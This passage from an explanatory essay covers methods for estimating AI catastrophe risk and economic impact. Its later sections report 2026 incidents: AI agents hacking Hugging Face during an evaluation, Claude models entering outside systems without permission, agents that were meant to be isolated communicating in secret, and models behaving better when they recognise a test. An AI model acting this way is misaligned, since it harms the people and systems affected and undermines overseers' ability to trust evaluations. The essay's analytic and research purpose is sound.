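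The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, using questions close to Carlsmith's steps but assuming that advanced AI arrives. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the combinations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why humans see no signs of other civilisations.

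Combining different people's answers is a weakness of the method. Suppose an optimist gives 10% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%. Their own totals are one in a million and 53%, which average about 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average total falls to 1.6%, because most combinations contain several of the optimist's figures. Mixing is right if the optimist's reasons for each step are unrelated, but people who are optimistic about AI at one step tend to be optimistic at the others. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the simple average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%.

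That 9.6% is six times the headline figure. Both are averages of the same simulation results, but the headline figure is a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and one with a 20% risk, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the risks is about 10% and the geometric mean is 1.4%.

For someone who doesn't know which world they live in, the probability of catastrophe is about 10%, because out of 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, one safe planet and 200 dangerous ones would be expected to suffer a catastrophe. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use this figure. The geometric mean can't be a probability here, because it gives a 1.4% chance of catastrophe and an 89% chance of survival, which don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead,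 as the economist did, removes that inconsistency but still gives only a 1.6% chance of catastrophe.

The geometric mean describes a typical estimate when estimates differ by factors of ten. It can also be a good way to combine forecasts from people who have looked at the same evidence, and it has done well in tests on ordinary forecasting questions. The 1.6% is therefore a fair summary of what the respondents' mixed opinions typically imply, but a poor guide to betting or spending. Uncertainty about the steps does not lower the probability by itself. If the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means.

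The spread of results is more useful than either average. If the risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, research that shows which it is could be very valuable. The economist makes this point too. However, the simulated worlds are combinations of survey answers, so they can't show how often real worlds would be dangerous.

### Fault trees and lists of routes

Engineers have long used fault trees, the method behind the 1975 reactor study, to include several routes to the same disaster. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary, multiplying their conditional probabilities, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Two independent causes with a 10% chance each give a 1% chance of disaster through an AND gate and 19% through an OR gate. An event tree runs forward from a first failure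 through the success or failure of each safeguard. Carlsmith's chain resembles one branch of an event tree.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a machine that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Six conditions must all hold near the top:

- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds the first self-improving system.
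- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- It doesn't adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Further down, OR gates add alternatives. For example, the first system might copy a human brain or have an entirely new design. Several boxes marked "other" cover possibilities Barrett and Baum hadn't thought of. These boxes make the tree formally complete, but nobody knows what probabilities to assign them.

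Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, and at two points in their tree they couldn't choose between an AND gate and an OR gate. They labeled these gates "AND/OR?", which is more honest than picking one. The tree lists four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in beforehand, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. If any one of them is enough, a disaster requires all four to fail (AND), but if all are necessary, it requires only one to fail (OR). If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. More careful estimates of the 50% wouldn't show which gate is right.

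*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces a path to extinction that starts with a hazard involving AI. The hazard causes harm in the real world, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, someone who shows that AI could cause a global disaster still has to explain why scattered groups of survivors wouldn't recover. The paper takes the name "failure-mode analysis" from engineering, where it usually means listing the ways each part of a machine can fail and scoring how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each failure is. The paper assigns no such scores and gives no probability of extinction.

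Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a route that bypasses most of these links. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer realistically take them back. This could happen without a sudden disaster, and so without the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to cover every way that events involving AI could kill all or almost all humans. They sort these events by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual, or the AI itself. In their story where nobody intends it, robots come to do nearly all production and consumption, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. In their story about states, each country's drones automatically respond to any border crossing,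 and the exchanges escalate into a world war.

These categories cover every case, and Critch and Tsimerman put any event that fits several into the first one that matches. An analyst could therefore add up the categories' probabilities without counting anything twice. Carlsmith's chain has no place for killings that people intend, so his 5% leaves out part of the risk. But long lists can push totals up for the same reason that long chains push them down. Someone who never gives a category less than 2% will get at least 10% from five categories, and at least 20% after splitting each in two. Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities, and a complete list of possibilities doesn't show that any of them is likely.

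### Engineering methods for present systems

Since 2025 several groups have tried to adapt the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why fault trees alone are not enough. Engineers can't divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into transformers and cables. An AI system may also fail in new ways that its designers did not include in the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to analysing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They ask assessors to trace paths from a system's abilities to social harms, write down every assumption, and choose a broad band of probability, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a precise figure. Such a band would have suited Carlsmith's original report, where the central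 estimate varied but stayed between 1% and 10%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two approaches to modeling more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks. In one, analysts take a type of attack and estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. They base their first estimates on past attacks, then ask experts how much an AI model's score on a hacking test should change each one. A computer repeatedly draws random values for these quantities to produce a range for the yearly damage.

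The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. This handles linked causes better, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as when attackers adapt to a new defence and defenders respond.

Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. This can make the estimated risk much too low. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if an AI system that can fool one of them can fool them all.

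Analysts can compare a forecast of cyber damage with later losses, though participants at the workshop warned that reports of damage vary widely. They also expected attacks carried out without AI, which analysts need as a baseline, to become hard to find. European rules require developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the experts don't agree on what that is. Analysts modelling superintelligence would face all these problems and would have no past losses to check their forecasts against.

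### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the model behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory, model and calculations are all correct. Either A is true or it isn't, so X can happen in two ways:

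P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the chain rule to each part gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a careful report puts the risk from an experiment at one in a billion, the report is 99.9% likely to be sound, and the risk is one in a thousand if it isn't. The possibility that the report is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is mistaken adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Experts do make serious mistakes. Physicists expected six megatons from one hydrogen bomb and got fifteen.

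The chance that an argument is unsound counts most heavily against very low estimates of AI risk. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk is 0.01%, is 90% sure the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it weren't. Their overall estimate is then 0.109%, about eleven times the original figure. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is less sensitive. If the argument for it is 70% likely to be sound, the overall estimate falls to 3.8% if the risk is otherwise 1%, and rises to 6.5% if the risk is otherwise 10%.

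Neither the formula nor the argument can supply the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is wrong, so the forecaster has to rely on a survey, a reference class or a guess. Model error is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it doesn't determine which estimate should replace it.

### Where people disagree

Splitting a catastrophe into steps works better for finding where people disagree than for estimating its overall probability. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps.

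| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

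The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They expected powerful systems to arrive and to be hard to make safe, but they also expected people to stop those systems. When asked about all six steps together, they gave a probability of 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate steps. The figures differ because a group's typical answers to the steps need not multiply to its typical answer for all six together.

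Step five separates them most, and the 2022 survey found a similar split. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave a misbehaving AI about a three in four chance of escaping correction, while the others gave it roughly even odds. Disagreement about step six depends partly on what people value. Barrett and Baum, for instance, assume for the sake of analysis that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself, and more evidence about AI wouldn't settle whether it is.

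The table also shows which news should change people's minds. Companies now sell AI systems that plan and act, so a reader in 2026 might treat the first two steps as certain. That would almost double Carlsmith's total, to 9.9%, but would raise the product of the superforecasters' figures only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Swapping the two figures for step five, Carlsmith's 40% and the superforecasters' 5%, would change the totals far more. With the other steps at their original values, Carlsmith's total would fall to 0.6% and the superforecasters' would rise to 1.7%.

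## Economic models of the social consequences

Economists also build their estimates from separate parts, but most of their models predict growth rates or wages rather than catastrophes. Although economists have decades of data, their estimates of how much AI could add to yearly growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to tens of percentage points.

### The low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published the best-known low estimate that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a simple rule about costs. If a task makes up 10% of a firm's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 2%. For a whole economy, the rule becomes

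productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would increase the output from the same labour and capital by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He drew on earlier research suggesting that language models could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, and that firms would profit from automating about 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. In early experiments, AI tools had saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so this was a saving of 14.4% overall. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66% increase.

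Other economists have reached much higher figures without assuming superintelligence. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Like Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from research on which tasks GPT-4 could do, but they made different assumptions about adoption and profitability and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly 7 to 19 times his figure.

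Acemoglu's inputs exclude superintelligence. His list of tasks reflects what language models could do around 2023, his savings come from people using chatbots and similar tools, and he leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a blog post, objects to the last omission, arguing that more computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. If machines instead did half of the economy's work at 80% lower cost, total costs would fall by 40% and the same spending would buy 67% more, about a hundred times Acemoglu's gain. His calculation is a reasonable estimate for tools like those of 2024, but it is not evidence about the effects of a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

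### How growth could feed on itself

A company today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. If a country doubled its machines and buildings and kept the same workforce, output would rise by only about 26% under a common assumption, because the extra machines would have too few people to run them. Models of explosive growth remove this limit:

1. AI systems become able to do people's work, in research as well as production.
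2. Companies that want more workers buy chips and electricity, and don't have to wait twenty years for children to grow up.
3. The larger workforce produces more, and its owners spend part of the proceeds on more chips.
4. AI researchers find ideas that make every chip and factory more productive.
5. The extra output pays for still more AI workers and researchers.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed models of this kind in 2019. In some of them output becomes infinite within a finite time. Whether growth accelerates depends on a race between research effort, which increases, and the difficulty of finding new ideas, which increases too. A simplified equation shows what is at stake:

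growth rate = g₀ × A^b

Here A is the level of technology, which starts at 1, and g₀ is the initial growth rate. The exponent b is positive if the added research effort more than makes up for the added difficulty. In the table, g₀ is 10% a year in every case.

| b | Growth after 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 5.7% | 5% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | infinite |

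No real economy could produce infinite output, so the last entry means only that a limit missing from the equation would take over first. But the three economies start out looking the same and end up completely different, and nobody has measured b for an economy in which machines do the research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI able to broadly replace human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times faster, as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu give this roughly even odds by 2100 if such AI is developed.

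*GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, models a feedback loop in which spending on computing power makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems automate more work, and the resulting output funds further investment. The model includes adjustment costs, so building chip factories quickly is more expensive than building them gradually. Users can change the assumptions and see the results, which makes the simulation better suited to exploring scenarios than to choosing among them.

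### What could stop the loop

Many products need several inputs in fairly fixed proportions, so an input that stays expensive limits how cheap the product can become. A house needs both a design and a plot of land, so free designs would make houses only a little cheaper. If machines eliminated a share s of all costs and the other inputs stayed as expensive as before, the same spending could buy at most 1/(1 − s) times as much. That is twice as much if s is 50%, and 100 times as much if s is 99%. Economists call the underlying problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago.

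This is one of nine objections to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu examine. Others include regulation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They find none of the nine decisive, but they don't think anyone should be confident of explosive growth, because land, energy and capital may be hard to expand quickly and governments might restrict the technology.

Bottlenecks are a strong objection to infinite growth but a weaker one to very fast growth. If they capped output at a hundred times its present level, the economy could still grow 20% a year for about 25 years. A superintelligence might also raise the cap by finding substitutes for whatever was scarce.

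### Why wages depend on the last tasks

Fast growth could make workers rich or leave them with almost nothing. Suppose that making one unit of goods takes an hour of work, spread over many tasks that are all necessary, and that workers earn one unit an hour. Machines then take over a share β of the tasks, at a cost of m units for each hour of work they replace. If competition keeps prices equal to costs, the wage w satisfies

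βm + (1 − β)w = 1, so w = (1 − βm) / (1 − β)

The table assumes that machines cost a tenth of the original wage (m = 0.1).

| Share of tasks machines can do | Hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 9.1 |
| 99% | 90 |
| 100% | 0.1 |

Cheap machines make people's work more valuable as long as some necessary task still requires people. Once machines can do everything, employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs. Anton Korinek modelled such an economy in 2024. Karger and colleagues report that its productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

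The example is too optimistic in the middle rows, because it assumes that everyone who loses a job can move to the remaining tasks. A former driver may not be able to do the last 1% of work in a laboratory. The example also assumes that customers can't do without the human part. However, some tasks, such as leading a religious service, may stay human because people prefer it. The definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all" domains, so the wage forecast depends on which domains are left out.

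### What the 2026 figures settle

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December the bureau raised the figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This 0.3-point revision is about four times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to productivity in a year, so one year's data can't confirm or refute his estimate. Since late 2019 productivity has grown 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

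Ordinary growth is also consistent with the explosive models, in which growth accelerates sharply only after machines can replace most human labour. They haven't done so yet. Several years of growth at 5% or more in a rich country would be much harder for Acemoglu's side to explain.

Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). But the decline began long before language models. Workers' share of nonfarm business income, a different measure, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), and had already reached roughly 54–57% by the 2010s. Michael Barr of the Federal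 Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

Even if AI caused the latest drop in labour's share, forecasters couldn't simply extrapolate it, because in the wage model the share can fall and then recover. With half of all tasks automated and machines only slightly cheaper than people (m = 0.9), labour's share is 55% and the wage is 1.1. If the same machines become much cheaper (m = 0.1), the share recovers to 95% and the wage rises to 1.9. A falling share could therefore be an early stage of either rising wages or a wage collapse.

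Studies of particular groups might give earlier signals, but they conflict. Karger and colleagues cite American research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but the fall was only weakly related to whether their employers had adopted AI.

### What experts expect

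Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. As in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, participants considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in the five years before 2050.

| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
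|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Under rapid progress, the economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth.

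The economists seem to expect bottlenecks to limit growth, since they forecast that machines that surpass people at most tasks will add only one percentage point to it. History offers some support, because electricity and computers took decades to spread. But people still did most of the thinking in those decades, and the models of explosive growth describe an economy in which they no longer do. The sample is also small and selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got 121 usable responses, although reweighting the economists to resemble those invited made little difference.

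Karger and colleagues found that forecasters' disagreement about the long run was mostly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The forecasters will therefore have to see AI's economic effects, not just improvements in the systems, before they agree.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects somewhat more growth, according to a June and July 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The median forecast for developing economies is close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries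 and close poor countries' usual route out of poverty.

The panel also expects large gains in health. Its median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. It forecasts 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs such gains against the chance of extinction. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls the yearly risk "completely made up". The model doesn't estimate the danger, only how much of it would be worth accepting. Society should keep using the AI as long as

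δ × v ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The yearly cost is then 0.01 × 6, or 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.10. As people get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

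How soon that happens depends on how much people value extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction (economists call this log utility), v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much. By then the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, people should stop after four and a half years, when they consume 57% more and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost at the outset is 0.12, so they shouldn't start in either case.

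Jones then considers a one-time gamble and adds two larger prizes. One is infinite consumption, and the other is a halved death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Satisfaction from each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 35% | 93% | 57% |
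| Half the previous one | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the previous one | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because satisfaction has a ceiling. In the middle row, people today are at 6 on a scale that stops at 7, and ordinary growth would take them part of the way toward 7 anyway. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, and it justifies far more risk because a year of life gained offsets a year of life lost.

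The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Someone who accepted that figure and the middle row's assumptions would narrowly reject the gamble if it offered only 10% growth, but eagerly accept it if it also offered longer lives. The decision depends as much on the assumptions about satisfaction and medicine as on the probability.

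Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing, so they would accept less risk. The model also omits the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

### Consequences without a model

Jones's model gives every survivor the same consumption, so it can't represent the difference between a prosperous democracy and a world in which one company owns everything. Karger and colleagues' forecast of the richest tenth's wealth comes closer to capturing this difference, but wealth is only part of power, since a billionaire in a democracy can still lose a court case or an election.

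No comparable model exists for a lasting concentration of power. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has forecast how many large economies will be authoritarian, but its forecasts are judgements, not the output of equations. Growth models relate quantities that statisticians have measured for decades, but political power has no agreed unit, and nobody has estimated how control of AI turns into control of a state. The mechanism people fear is fairly clear. Rulers have always needed others to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power, and machines could remove all three needs. Oil states are a partial comparison, because governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes tend to be less democratic, though political scientists dispute how much of this the oil causes. Even oil states need soldiers, so the comparison can't show how long a regime would last without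 human soldiers.

Economists also have little evidence about life without work. The panel expects average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only slightly, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI progresses. Many panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average. But neither event permanently put most people out of work.

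## What observation of present AI systems can show

Evaluators can test AI systems now, while economists have to wait for AI to change the economy before they can check their models. But every system evaluators test is weaker than a superintelligence, so its consequences can only be inferred from the results. People infer future ability from the trend in ability, the behaviour of future systems from that of present ones, and safety from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

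### From a trend in ability to future ability

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

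In March 2025 the best public models had horizons of about one hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Earlier growth was slower, with a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run, according to Greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

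The length of task that AI models can complete must double a little over six times to reach 2,000 hours, which is a working year for a person. Models would reach that length in the autumn of 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if each takes 210 days, and the data can't show which pace will hold.

Errors in the measured time horizons affect the forecast less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the times recorded for humans could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about four months.

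However, ability is getting harder to measure. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and once a model solves nearly all of them, measuring further improvement depends on the few long ones left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 early that year was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on work that takes days is slow and expensive.

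A doubled horizon also doesn't mean doubled ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. The horizon is also limited as a measure of superintelligence. It compares models with people, so a task that no person can do has no place on the scale, and the chart can't distinguish a machine slightly better than people from one that vastly exceeds them.

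The trend may also make AI look more capable than it is, because it comes from tasks that can be checked automatically, which are easier to train models on. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and warns that it may not extend to other work. METR has begun to test judgement as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Even so, the newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that test judgement to remain hard to establish.

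### When the trend speeds itself up

Extrapolation also assumes that the causes of past progress will keep driving it at the same rate, which fails if AI takes over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, since much of the evidence comes from models Anthropic uses internally.

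Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, tried to work out what a doubling in the rate of AI progress implies. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the work has to be four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten now that the easier ideas have been found. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

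Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In the growth models, the exponent b determines whether it compounds, that is, whether extra research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The best evidence so far is one company's record over only one year, and outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

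The trend is still a good reason to take early dates for superintelligence seriously. But p(doom) is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it ends badly if it does, and the trend is evidence only about the first. The second depends on how such a system would behave.

### From present behaviour to a successor's

In several incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions and affected real people or organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside computer systems without permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw Claude Mythos 5 exceed the scope of a security test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An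 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Nine in 43 is 21%, and allowing for chance, the true rate in that test could be from about 11% to 35%. That rate is for one model on one kind of task, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. A successor will have different training and face different incentives.

The incidents are more useful as evidence about whether restraints can fail at all. David Thorstad argued that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that a machine would lack the restraints that keep people from robbing banks. Restraints failed in these incidents. At Hugging Face, agents gained access to a system to learn how an evaluation worked, which is a small-scale example of the pattern that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But the agents didn't try to gain anything like permanent control over humanity, so the incidents don't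 establish the catastrophic version of the thesis.

How much an incident should change someone's mind about a hypothesis depends on how likely the incident would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that present training methods would produce a superintelligence willing to break any rule that stood in its way. If incidents like these were 80% likely under that hypothesis and 20% likely otherwise, the reader should raise that estimate to 50%. A more sceptical reader might think that careless testing made such incidents 60% likely even with sound training methods, and should then go only from 20% to 25%. There is some support for the second view, because in Anthropic's four incidents the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected it to the real internet.

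Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, she writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the incidents, together with faster progress, led a number of researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing development soon. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues, but still treats the incidents as serious.

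Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI repeated its test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models recognising the test more often.

### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell, or at least suspect, that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a crude version. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. A language model can develop this ability without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal of text about AI evaluations and test scenarios can be noticeably artificial.

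A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes a good result misleading only if the model would behave worse without that suspicion. In that case, evaluations can greatly understate how often the model misbehaves in real use. For example, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but misbehave a quarter of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 1% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, it will misbehave in 22.5% of them.

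Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real. This may explain part of Claude's conduct in the four incidents. It is a weaker explanation for Mythos 5's conduct, because the model attacked just as often when AISI replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person.

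Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Developers can likewise monitor AI systems in real use, which avoids the artificiality of tests and catches many kinds of misconduct. But the risk of an existential catastrophe depends most on what a system would do with a real chance to take control, and nobody can safely give it that chance to find out. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests.

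### From the absence of harm to safety

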